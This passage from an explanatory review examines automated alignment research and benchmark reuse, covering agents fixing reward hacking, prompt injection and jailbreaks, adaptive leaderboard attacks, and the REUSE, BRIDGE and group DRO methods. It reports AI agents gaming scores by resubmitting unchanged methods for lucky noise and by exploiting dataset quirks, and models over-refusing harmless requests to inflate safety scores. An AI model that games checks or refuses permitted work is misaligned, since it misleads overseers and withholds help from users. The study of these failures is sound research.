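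The hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the scored ones in new scenarios. The experimenters treat lying under pressure from a user and lying on instruction, for example, as separate mechanisms. The ten successes are therefore evidence that the fixes extend to new situations of the same kind, but weaker evidence that they would work on a model that lies for a different reason.

### The reward-hacking suite

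For reward hacking, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B. The scored benchmarks included multiple-choice and free-form questions from a 2024 study by Nishimura-Gasparian and co-authors, labelled "revealed reward" and "world-affecting reward". They also included a rubric-tampering test from 2024 work by Denison and co-authors, in which the model can alter the rubric used to grade it. The hidden benchmark used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-adventure games in which the choices that earn the most reward are often unethical.

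The agents closed 96% of the headroom after trying 44 methods, compared with 151 to 221 for each of the other faults. They also outperformed the best of five proposals by human researchers almost immediately. The winning method improved the MACHIAVELLI result too, which suggests it had not merely fitted the style of the scored questions.

This result concerns a model's behaviour when a prompt offers it a proxy to exploit, but in practice reward hacking often develops during reinforcement learning, as a system discovers over thousands of attempts that a shortcut earns more reward. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A small model that declines to tamper with a rubric in a short test might still learn to write a lookup table if training rewarded it.

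### What happened with only one benchmark

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, the experimenters gave a prompt-injection team only one score, from the Open Prompt Injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two others, both drawn from an online game called Tensor Trust, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. The geometric-mean rule gives the method zero, whereas the average over the three benchmarks, about 20%, would suggest moderate progress.

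A chart in the paper includes a fourth result that the text omits. On InjecAgent, which tests agents that use tools, the same method closed 69.4% of the headroom, although the team had never optimised for it. InjecAgent is also the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main experiment. Had the team checked this method only on InjecAgent, they would have concluded that training on one benchmark generalised very well. The two Tensor Trust scores contradict that conclusion, so a single held-out benchmark can mislead even when nobody has used it for selection.

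The second ablation (a rerun with one part of the design removed) covered jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team. The experimenters then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks it had not been optimised for. For each winner, one score rose and two fell, and the average change was no more than 0.03 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1.

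These ablations are good evidence that success on one benchmark is a poor guide to success on others. But they cover only two of the ten faults, and the prompt-injection result comes from a single team. The paper also has no ablation in which agents try to raise the average score on the same several benchmarks, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from more varied tests and how much from requiring improvement on all of them.

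### When every safety score rises for the same wrong reason

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score on one jailbreak benchmark or ten, because these benchmarks contain only requests that it should refuse. In the jailbreak ablation, the experimenters guarded against this by also testing models on harmless requests and rejecting those that refused too many.

The rejected methods had much better safety scores. They closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods, and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 43.1%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of the harmless requests, below the 58% that the check required.

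In two later runs, Chen and colleagues gave teams of twelve agents a week to correct ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Petri supplied the scores. With this many scores, the plain geometric mean was too strict, since one behaviour that failed to improve would reduce the whole score to zero. They used a softer version:

$$\text{score}=\frac{|I|}{10}\left(\prod_{i\in I}c_i\right)^{1/|I|}$$

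Here $c_i$ is the share of headroom closed on behaviour $i$, and $I$ is the set of behaviours that improved. A method scores 20% whether it closes 20% of the headroom on all ten behaviours or 40% on five and none on the rest. Because a method can get worse on some behaviours under this formula, a separate check rejected any method with a significant decline.

The best accepted version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.6%. The agents also produced a version that scored 48.0%, but the experimenters rejected it because it refused harmless requests too often. The rejected version improved on all ten behaviours and beat the accepted version on nine, so it would have satisfied the rule that every set must improve. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved over-refusal. On the larger model, every rejected version that outscored the best accepted one also over-refused.

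This fault showed up on a measurement that gives a bad score for refusing everything. Adding an eleventh kind of harm to the audit would not have exposed it, because refusing everything would have scored well there too.

Even then, the search tends to end up at the edge of what a check allows, as we should expect of an optimiser. On a scale from 1 to 10, the original 32-billion-parameter model had an over-refusal rating of 1.011, and the limit was 1.024. The winner was accepted with a rating of 1.047 because the check rejects a model only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above the limit, and the lower end of the winner's interval was exactly at the limit. In practical terms, the increase in refusals is tiny.

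### How much damage the capability check could miss

The main experiment's check on general ability was looser. It used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. With so few questions, the confidence intervals were wide, so the check usually caught a drop only if it exceeded about 11 to 13 points.

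MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten reported methods. But IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward-hacking method also lost 10 points on GSM8K. Each drop was small enough to pass and could, on its own, be noise.

Taken together, the IFEval drops are hard to explain by chance. If the methods did no harm, ten drops in ten runs would be about as unlikely as the ten improvements on the hidden benchmarks. This comparison is rough because all ten runs used the same prompts and some started from the same model. Still, anyone who accepts the safety gains because they are consistent should also accept that the methods probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

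The capability check is less strict than the safety rule, because a safety score had to rise, while a capability score only had to avoid a statistically detectable drop. A stricter developer could reject any method unless the data ruled out a drop of, say, 3 points. Since noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, reducing the margin from 12 points to 3 takes 16 times as many questions, or about 3,200 instead of 200. That would add a lot of computation in a search that tests more than a hundred methods, though developers could run the longer test only on the finalists.

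### Do higher scores keep bringing better behaviour?

If agents were gradually learning to game the benchmarks, audit results should stop improving, or get worse, as benchmark scores rise. Chen and colleagues looked for this in two of the ten faults. They ranked the methods that passed the capability check and had a geometric mean above zero, picked four spanning the ranking, and ran 100 audits on each, with lower ratings being better.

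| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the gain came in the lower half of the ranking. For deception, the top method was rated slightly worse than the one near the median, although the difference was well within the margin of error. Gaming would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in 30 minutes of training. Or the audit rating may improve steadily with the logarithm of the benchmark score, in which case the flattening comes from the scale of the graph. The experimenters give these explanations and say that four methods per fault are too few to settle the question.

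The lowest-ranked method for deception had improved on all three scored benchmarks, but its audit rating was significantly worse than the untrained model's. This is not very surprising, because the agents tried 163 methods, and a method with no real effect improves on all three benchmarks one time in eight. A developer who accepted any method that improved on every benchmark could have accepted this one.

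### Trying again for a lucky score

A monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. The count includes only cases the monitor could recognise, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

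Requiring improvement on several sets reduces the benefit of luck but does not eliminate it. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score, the geometric mean across three benchmarks, was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third. If luck raised that 8% alone to 12%, the overall score would rise to 30%. From a baseline of 50%, this takes only two more correct answers per hundred, which is well within the noise of a 200-question test. The geometric mean is most sensitive to the weakest set, so it concentrates the search there but also magnifies the noise in that set's score.

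In *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), researchers at Arcadia Impact describe three projects in which teams of four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. In one, a language model graded a piece of writing. The agents soon worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the text in search of a higher grade, so after about 150 submissions it had barely changed. In the most successful project, the metric reached its maximum almost at once. With no score left to raise, the agents made harder tests of their own and improved their methods against those. A rerun with one fewer agent went much the same way, though two runs of one task can't show that removing the score was the cause.

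### The earlier study with a single score

A study from April 2026 shows what the same general approach did with one target. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, the task of training a strong model using only labels from a much weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

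where $a_{\text{teacher}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, $a_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from it, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. The agents worked on one kind of task, judging which of two chat replies is better, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

The agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days, whereas two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents, for instance, trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the best-scoring one.

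The researchers then applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where it still doubled the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at programming. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method relying on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. If the search had also scored methods on programming, it would have revealed this weakness before anyone chose the method.

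A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, produced an improvement of 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues call it one of several top performers, with a chat score of 0.78. The trial is therefore little evidence of whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked at that scale. According to both accounts, the researchers tried only one simple way of getting judgements from the larger model.

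Anthropic concluded that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given, and recommended letting them test against several datasets during the search. The August study did this, and its methods carried over to new benchmarks more consistently than those from the earlier study. But it also used a newer model for its agents, a different kind of task and tighter controls on what they could submit, so we can't attribute the improvement to the extra benchmarks alone.

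The earlier study also shows why the additional sets must not share the patterns that agents can exploit in training. In mathematics, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could label answers without using the weak teacher. In programming, they grouped solutions by which AI model seemed to have written them, since some models were right more often. The researchers had separate test questions that were meant to be unlike the training data, taken from a mathematics competition and from harder programming problems. High-scoring methods that relied on such patterns also did well on those questions, because the patterns were still present in the new problems.

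## What happens when the same evaluation sets are used again and again?

Good test questions are expensive, so developers reuse evaluation sets many times. Each round of results influences what they try next. After enough rounds, the scores can be far too high, even if the questions have no flaws and nobody outside the evaluation team has seen them.

### Fixed candidates and adaptive ones

Suppose a developer settles on $k$ candidates before anyone draws the $n$ test items. Each measured score is then an average of independent results, and a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it strays from the true value. Adding up the chances of error for all the candidates gives

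$$P(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep every error within 5 points with 95% probability, the developer needs about 2,120 items for 1,000 candidates and about 3,500 for a million. The number of items grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, $k$, so extra candidates require very few additional items.

This calculation no longer holds once the developer uses earlier scores to design a new candidate, because the candidate then depends on the test items. Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will score about 55%. The attacker then reverses the answers in every set that scored below half, so that each set is right slightly more often than chance, and takes a majority vote on each question. The result scores about 79%, but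 the same procedure would get 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt described a version of this attack in 2015.

If the evaluator returns exact scores, the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of submissions, $k$, to limit this attack. If the evaluator instead adds a little random noise to each score, the required size grows with $\sqrt k$ in the worst case. No method that must report a score for every submission can improve on that rate. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million multiplies $\sqrt k$ by about 32, but raises the requirement for fixed candidates by only 65%.

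### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and co-authors proposed the *reusable holdout* in 2015. The developer can see only a separate training set and must use a program to query the hidden data. When the developer asks for a quantity such as a model's accuracy, the program follows these steps.

1. It calculates the quantity on the training set and on the hidden set.
2. If the two values agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training value. The developer could have worked this out alone, so the only news is that the two values are close.
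3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden value plus some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any single hidden item from having much effect on the answers, so a developer who relies on those answers can't fit the hidden set closely. The hidden set must grow roughly with the square root of the budget but only with the logarithm of the total number of questions. The method therefore works well when most answers match the training data, but less well for models that get nearly every training example right, because almost every question about them uses up some of the budget.

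Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is meant for competitions, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. The evaluator computes each new entry's score on the hidden set. If the score beats the published record by more than a margin $\eta$, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the old record stands and the entrant learns nothing more.

With a margin of one point, the record can change at most 100 times, however many entries arrive. Later entries can depend on the hidden set only through this history of records. For $k$ entries and a margin of $\eta$, there are at most about $(k/\eta)^{1/\eta}$ histories, and each one determines what the entrants would submit next. The evaluator can therefore apply the bound for fixed candidates to every history and add up the chances of error. The logarithm of the number of histories is $(1/\eta)\ln(k/\eta)$, so the required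 test set grows only with $\log k$.

The random-answer attack gains little against the Ladder, because only a handful of random entries will ever beat the record by the margin. However, entrants get no score for an entry that falls short, and the Ladder does not register real improvements smaller than the margin.

### Why older benchmarks held up

Researchers reused popular image benchmarks for years without any of this protection, and the results were better than theory had led people to fear. Recht and co-authors followed the original procedures to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks. According to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed, and differences between the old and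 new images explained most of the drop. Roelofs and co-authors examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little sign of severe overfitting.

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers mostly respond to convincing improvements over the best previous result, and so behave as if they were using the Ladder. Mania and co-authors offered another explanation in 2019. Models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer than a thousand different attempts to fit the test.

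Fregonara and colleagues ran their own experiment on hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they picked the best of 30 random settings twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score inflated the result, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model type and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the variation between runs. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same settings. The ranking of models barely changed when every model was tuned by test score.

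This is good evidence that picking among a few dozen settings does little harm. But the settings were chosen at random, so no result influenced the next attempt, and the experiment doesn't test the kind of feedback that makes the majority-vote attack work.

### Several criteria and several leaders

The Ladder assumes a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied what happens when a benchmark has several criteria and users can weight them as they like. In their *weighted leaderboard*, each model $f$ has a profile $R(f)$ of $d$ true losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better. In each round, a developer submits a model, and a user asks for a weighting $w$ whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The evaluator must estimate

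$$V_t(w)=\min_{s\le t}\,\langle w,R(f_s)\rangle$$

which is the lowest weighted average loss among all the models submitted so far. As with the Ladder, the evaluator doesn't have to score models that aren't in the lead.

The difficulty is that many more models can take the lead when users weight the criteria differently. Allouah and Duchi's example has two criteria and three models, with profiles $b_1=(0.1,0.9)$, $b_2=(0.4,0.4)$ and $b_3=(0.9,0.1)$, where lower scores are better. With equal weights, $b_1$ scores 0.5, $b_2$ sets a new record with 0.4, and $b_3$ scores 0.5, so $b_3$ would not change an ordinary leaderboard. But for a user who cares only about the second criterion, $b_3$ scores 0.1, which beats the previous best of 0.4. Each of the three models has been best under some weighting, so all three have affected the published results.

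*Frontier capacity* is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new one beats all the earlier ones by at least a margin $\gamma$ under some allowed weighting. With a single weighting, the capacity is about $1/\gamma$, as it is for the Ladder. When users may choose any weighting, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

A large capacity lets an attacker learn a lot of information. The attacker prepares a long sequence of this kind and adds a small unknown quantity to each profile, such as the average of some function over the hidden items. Each profile takes the lead under its own weighting, so the published record reveals the unknown quantity, and the attacker can use it to choose the next question. The attacker can therefore get the answer to one adaptive question per round, even though the leaderboard supposedly reports only the leader.

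For a fixed accuracy and a fixed chance of failure, the smallest sufficient test set has size

$$n_\star=\begin{cases}\Theta_d(\log k) & \text{for any fixed number of criteria } d\\ \Theta(\sqrt k) & \text{when } d\ge C\log k\end{cases}$$

Here $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to", and $C$ is a constant. Between the two regimes, the penalty for adaptive reuse rises exponentially with $d$. With a million submissions, the natural logarithm of $k$ is about 14, but Allouah and Duchi don't give a value for $C$, so we can't conclude that a benchmark becomes unsafe at 14 criteria. Reporting only the leading model's name does not remove the $\sqrt k$ penalty.

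They also give a method, the Frontier Ladder, that achieves the logarithmic rate when $d$ is fixed. It keeps a new profile only if, in a noisy test, the profile beats the retained ones by a margin under some weighting. It then stores the profile with added noise and answers every request from the stored profiles. Restricting the weightings also helps. If users may ask about only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows in proportion to $d$, and the $\sqrt k$ rate appears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

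These results concern weighted averages, and the lowest score across several sets is not a weighted average with fixed weights. But the argument behind the Ladder still applies if the evaluator publishes only the lowest score. That score can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, and it is accurate whenever all $d$ scores behind it are. Requiring all $d$ to be accurate adds only a factor of $d$ inside the logarithm. A worst-case rule therefore doesn't make a benchmark become unreliable unusually fast with reuse.

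Publishing the score on every set reveals much more than publishing only the lowest score, because anyone can then calculate any weighted average. Developers usually want the individual scores, since they can't tell what to fix from the lowest score alone. For example, the evaluator in the automated-researcher study with several benchmarks per fault returned a score for each benchmark.

### Attacks on real benchmarks

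Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks to see whether the problem arises with realistic test sizes. Their attacker builds *routers*, programs that send each question to one of two existing language models. Each router chooses between the models by a random rule, so one router is little better than another. The attacker submits up to 32,768 routers (2,048 for LiveBench), keeps those that receive favourable feedback, and combines them by majority vote into one final router.

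They compared two kinds of feedback. *Scalar* feedback reveals a router's overall score only if it sets a new record. *Pareto* feedback reveals a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. Part of the data served as the reused test set, and another part stayed hidden until the end.

| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
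|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the published best score and the best score on the hidden part. The table gives its 90th percentile over 250 trials, so one trial in ten had a gap at least this large. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the genuine models on the reused part but not on the hidden part. No final router ranked first on the hidden part in any trial.

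Publishing one fixed aggregate leaks less information than publishing every criterion, but it isn't safe by itself because the scalar attack still produced a false winner in about half the trials. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a submission to beat earlier ones by more than half a point reduced false winners to 8.4% with scalar feedback and 66.8% with Pareto feedback.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Their attacker was trying to fool the benchmarks and made tens of thousands of submissions to most of them, whereas the automated researchers tried at most 221 methods per fault. But an AI agent with no limit on submissions could easily make thousands of attempts.

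### Noise in the lowest score

Although a published minimum leaks little, it is a poor estimate of the worst true score. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 70% on each of ten sets, and each set has 100 items. The standard error on one set is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}\approx4.6$ points. The lowest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the centre, so the expected minimum is

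$$70-1.54\times4.6\approx 63\%$$

The system appears to have a 7-point weakness on one set, but chance alone determines which one. A developer who then trains on that set is responding to random variation.

Real weaknesses are also harder to see. If the true accuracy were 60% on one set and 70% on the other nine, the expected minimum would be about 59%. That is only about 4 points lower than if accuracy were 70% on all ten, even though the weak set is 10 points worse. The minimum also varies by around 4 points from one draw of the test items to the next.

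Choosing the candidate with the highest minimum score biases that score upward. If a developer compares 150 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 70% on every set, the best minimum among them will be about 69%. That is 6 points above a typical candidate's minimum, and the gap is due entirely to chance. Larger sets reduce both this upward error and the downward error from taking a minimum. With 1,600 items in each of the ten sets, the expected minimum for a single candidate rises to about 68%.

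### Accepting updates from a fixed test set

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a rule for deciding which of a system's repeated updates to keep. It extends the idea of counting histories. In each round, a search program proposes $K$ changes to the current system, and REUSE compares each changed version with the current one on the same $n$ test items. REUSE tells the search program which version it promoted, if any, but not the scores.

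The comparison is a sign test, which considers only the items where one version passes and the other fails. If a change brings no real improvement, the new version should win at most half of these. The test calculates how likely a result at least as good would be if each were a coin flip. REUSE then compares this probability with an allowance that shrinks as the number of possible histories grows. In round $t$, after $p$ earlier promotions, the error budget for one comparison is

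$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{1}{K\,N_{t,p}}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)},\qquad N_{t,p}=K^p\binom{t-1}{p}$$

$N_{t,p}$ is the number of possible histories. Its binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the rounds in which the $p$ promotions happened, and $K^p$ counts the possible sequences of winners. The separate factor of $K$ covers the current candidates. The terms in $t$ and $p$ in the denominator shrink the error budget fast enough to keep the total chance of error below $\alpha$, however long the run lasts. Half of each budget goes to the sign test and half to estimating a lower bound on the improvement.

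If the test items were drawn independently of everything the search started from, and promotion decisions are the only feedback, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every promotion in the run improves performance on the distribution that the test items came from. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a flaw that all such items share.

The price is that later improvements must be larger. Take $\alpha=0.05$ and $K=8$. In the first round, if two versions differ on 20 items, the new one must win 18 of them. In round 200, after five promotions, it would have to win 76 out of 76. The smallest improvement that the rule can reliably detect is roughly

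$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

where $d$ is now the share of items on which the versions differ. With 10,000 items and a 10% share, this rises from 1.2 points in the first round to 3.2 points in round 200.

Sun and colleagues show that a hostile search program could exploit a more lenient rule even if it sees only promotions. The program adds a meaningless variation to each small but real improvement. A promotion suggests that the variation happens to raise the score on this test set. After enough promotions, the program combines the variations that seemed to help into one change, which has no real benefit but scores well enough on the test set to be promoted. The construction applies to a broad class of rules that compare a score with a threshold, though not exactly to REUSE's sign test.

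The test of REUSE used a single task, classifying types of forest cover from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. A promotion counted as false if the new version did no better on 50,000 separate items. These are the results for 30 runs with 2,000 test items.

| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | True improvement (points) |
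|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest measured gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Error budget split evenly over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE made no false promotions and ended up about as good as the best rule. But splitting the budget evenly, which ignores adaptive reuse, also produced none. The experiment therefore shows that a strict test prevents false promotions, but not that counting histories was necessary here. The rule that took every gain made 75 mistakes but did no worse in the end, so the mistakes were mostly harmless on this task.

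The comparison also favoured REUSE because only its search program could improve a draft on development data before submitting it. This probably explains why REUSE made more promotions than the even split, even though its test is stricter for most of a run.

### Checking a single update

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) addresses the case where a developer has one set of labelled data and must use it both to choose the best of many possible changes to a model and to check whether that change is any good. The procedure divides the data into three parts, chooses the best change using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this so that each part is used once for testing. It pools the three sets of test results and resamples them 20,000 times to see how much the measured gain varies. It accepts a change only if the 5th percentile of the resampled gains exceeds half a point.

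Sunaryono compared this with accepting any change that improved the validation score, and used separate data to check which accepted updates were real improvements. On 11 datasets not used to design the method, the share of accepted updates that were false improvements fell from 19.1% to 1.1%. It fell from 20.0% to zero on 12 clinical tasks and from 20.7% to 1.7% on 1,400 synthetic ones.

False improvements came mostly from small gains. When the validation score rose by half a point or less, 38% to 64% of the changes that the simple rule accepted were false improvements, depending on the collection. For gains of more than two points, the figure was 0% to 4%. This pattern also supports the Ladder's use of a margin.

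BRIDGE has a weaker formal guarantee than REUSE. For the synthetic tasks, which are independent draws from one population, Sunaryono can say with 95% confidence that the share of false improvements is below 3.56%. This bound comes from checking the accepted updates on separate data afterwards, and it applies to the average over many tasks, not to any particular update. BRIDGE also usually rejects a real improvement if it is small or if there are too few data to confirm it.

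BRIDGE also doesn't protect a test set that developers use repeatedly. If the outcome of one decision shapes the next proposal, and the developer judges that proposal on the same labelled data, the part of the data used for judging has already influenced the proposal. Splitting the data again doesn't undo this. BRIDGE therefore suits a single decision on fresh data, while REUSE suits a long series of decisions on a fixed test set if the developer is willing to withhold the scores.

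### Drift without noise

Even a rule that never makes a statistical error can lead to a steady decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a constructed example in which a benchmark has $2k$ tasks and stops each one after a time limit. The first program solves every task correctly but takes longer than the limit on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is $2k$.

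Each update makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another. The measured score rises with the new fast answer but doesn't fall with the new wrong one, because the slow answer it replaced already counted as a failure. After $i$ updates, the measured score is $i$ and the true score is $2k-i$. With 20 tasks, ten updates raise the measured score from 0 to 10 while the true score falls from 20 to 10.

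Moser and colleagues show that if developers limit the time per task, the number of proposals and the time for generating each one, a program can apply the rule for accepting updates by testing every proposal. It will never accept a change that fails to raise the time-limited score, and it will always find an improvement in that score if the proposals include one. But this guarantee does not cover the score without a time limit. Neither REUSE nor BRIDGE would help, because each accepted change does improve the quantity they measure.

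The example does not depend on a dishonest agent. It would also hold for ten benchmarks that all used the same time limit, since the lowest of their scores could rise while every true score fell. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one, which would reveal the lost answers. The longer tests take more computing time, and it is not known how quickly the decline could grow in a system that adapts to their schedule.

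## What does training for the worst-performing distribution achieve?

A rule for accepting updates can only choose among versions that training has already produced. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead optimises worst-case performance during training. This can help a great deal when the score is right but some kinds of case are too rare to affect the average, though it helps much less when the score is wrong.

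Ordinary training minimises the average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. DRO minimises the largest expected loss over an uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct output and $\ell$ for the loss, and $\sup$ means the largest value over the set.

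The result depends heavily on what $\mathcal Q$ contains. If it includes every distribution within some distance of the training data, the worst one may be an implausible mix that no user would ever produce, and the model sacrifices ordinary performance to prepare for it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a narrower set. They divided the training data into $m$ known groups and let $\mathcal Q$ contain every mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest one, and the objective becomes

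$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group $g$. This version is called *group DRO*.

They chose groups that would expose a suspected shortcut. Their Waterbirds dataset contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so a model can do well by using the background and ignoring the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so the smallest group was sentences that contain such a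 word but still follow from the first.

### One update with two groups

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with all the weights adding up to 1. It repeats three steps.

1. Measure the loss $\ell_g$ on examples from each group.
2. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters slightly to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g\ell_g$.

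Suppose 95% of the training data belong to a common group with a loss of 0.2, and 5% to a rare group with a loss of 1.2. The weights start at 0.5 each, and $\eta=0.5$. Multiplying the weights by $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$ and $e^{0.6}\approx1.82$ respectively and rescaling them gives 0.38 for the common group and 0.62 for the rare group.

Now suppose one parameter controls how much the model relies on the background. Near its current value, each unit of extra reliance lowers the common group's loss by 0.5 and raises the rare group's loss by 1.0. Ordinary training weights the groups by size and calculates the effect of more reliance as

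$$0.95\times(-0.5)+0.05\times1.0=-0.425$$

This is a reduction in loss, so the model relies more on the background. With the new weights, the effect is

$$0.38\times(-0.5)+0.62\times1.0=+0.43$$

and the model relies less on it. If the losses barely changed, the next update would raise the rare group's weight to 0.73.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, the error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but the algorithm was stable in the experiments and added less than 5% to the running time.

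### When a network fits every training example

A large network can learn its training set perfectly, including the 56 water birds on land. Every group then has a loss close to zero, so every multiplier is close to 1 and the algorithm has nothing left to correct. The network may still do badly on new images from the rare group.

On all three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues tested, networks trained on average loss classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group, but their worst-group accuracy on test data was only 41% to 66%. Group DRO gave almost the same results on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group test accuracy by 17 points, although the paper's text describes the two methods as performing alike.

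Group DRO worked much better when the researchers prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One way was to penalise large parameter values 1,000 to 10,000 times as strongly as usual. Another was to stop training early, after one pass through the images or three passes through the text. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
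|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, trained to the end | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, trained to the end | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Stopping early made ordinary training much worse on the image tasks. A network that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and mistakes on 56 images out of 4,795 barely affect the average loss. Group DRO gives those mistakes much more weight. With both methods tuned, it improved worst-group accuracy by 28 percentage points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

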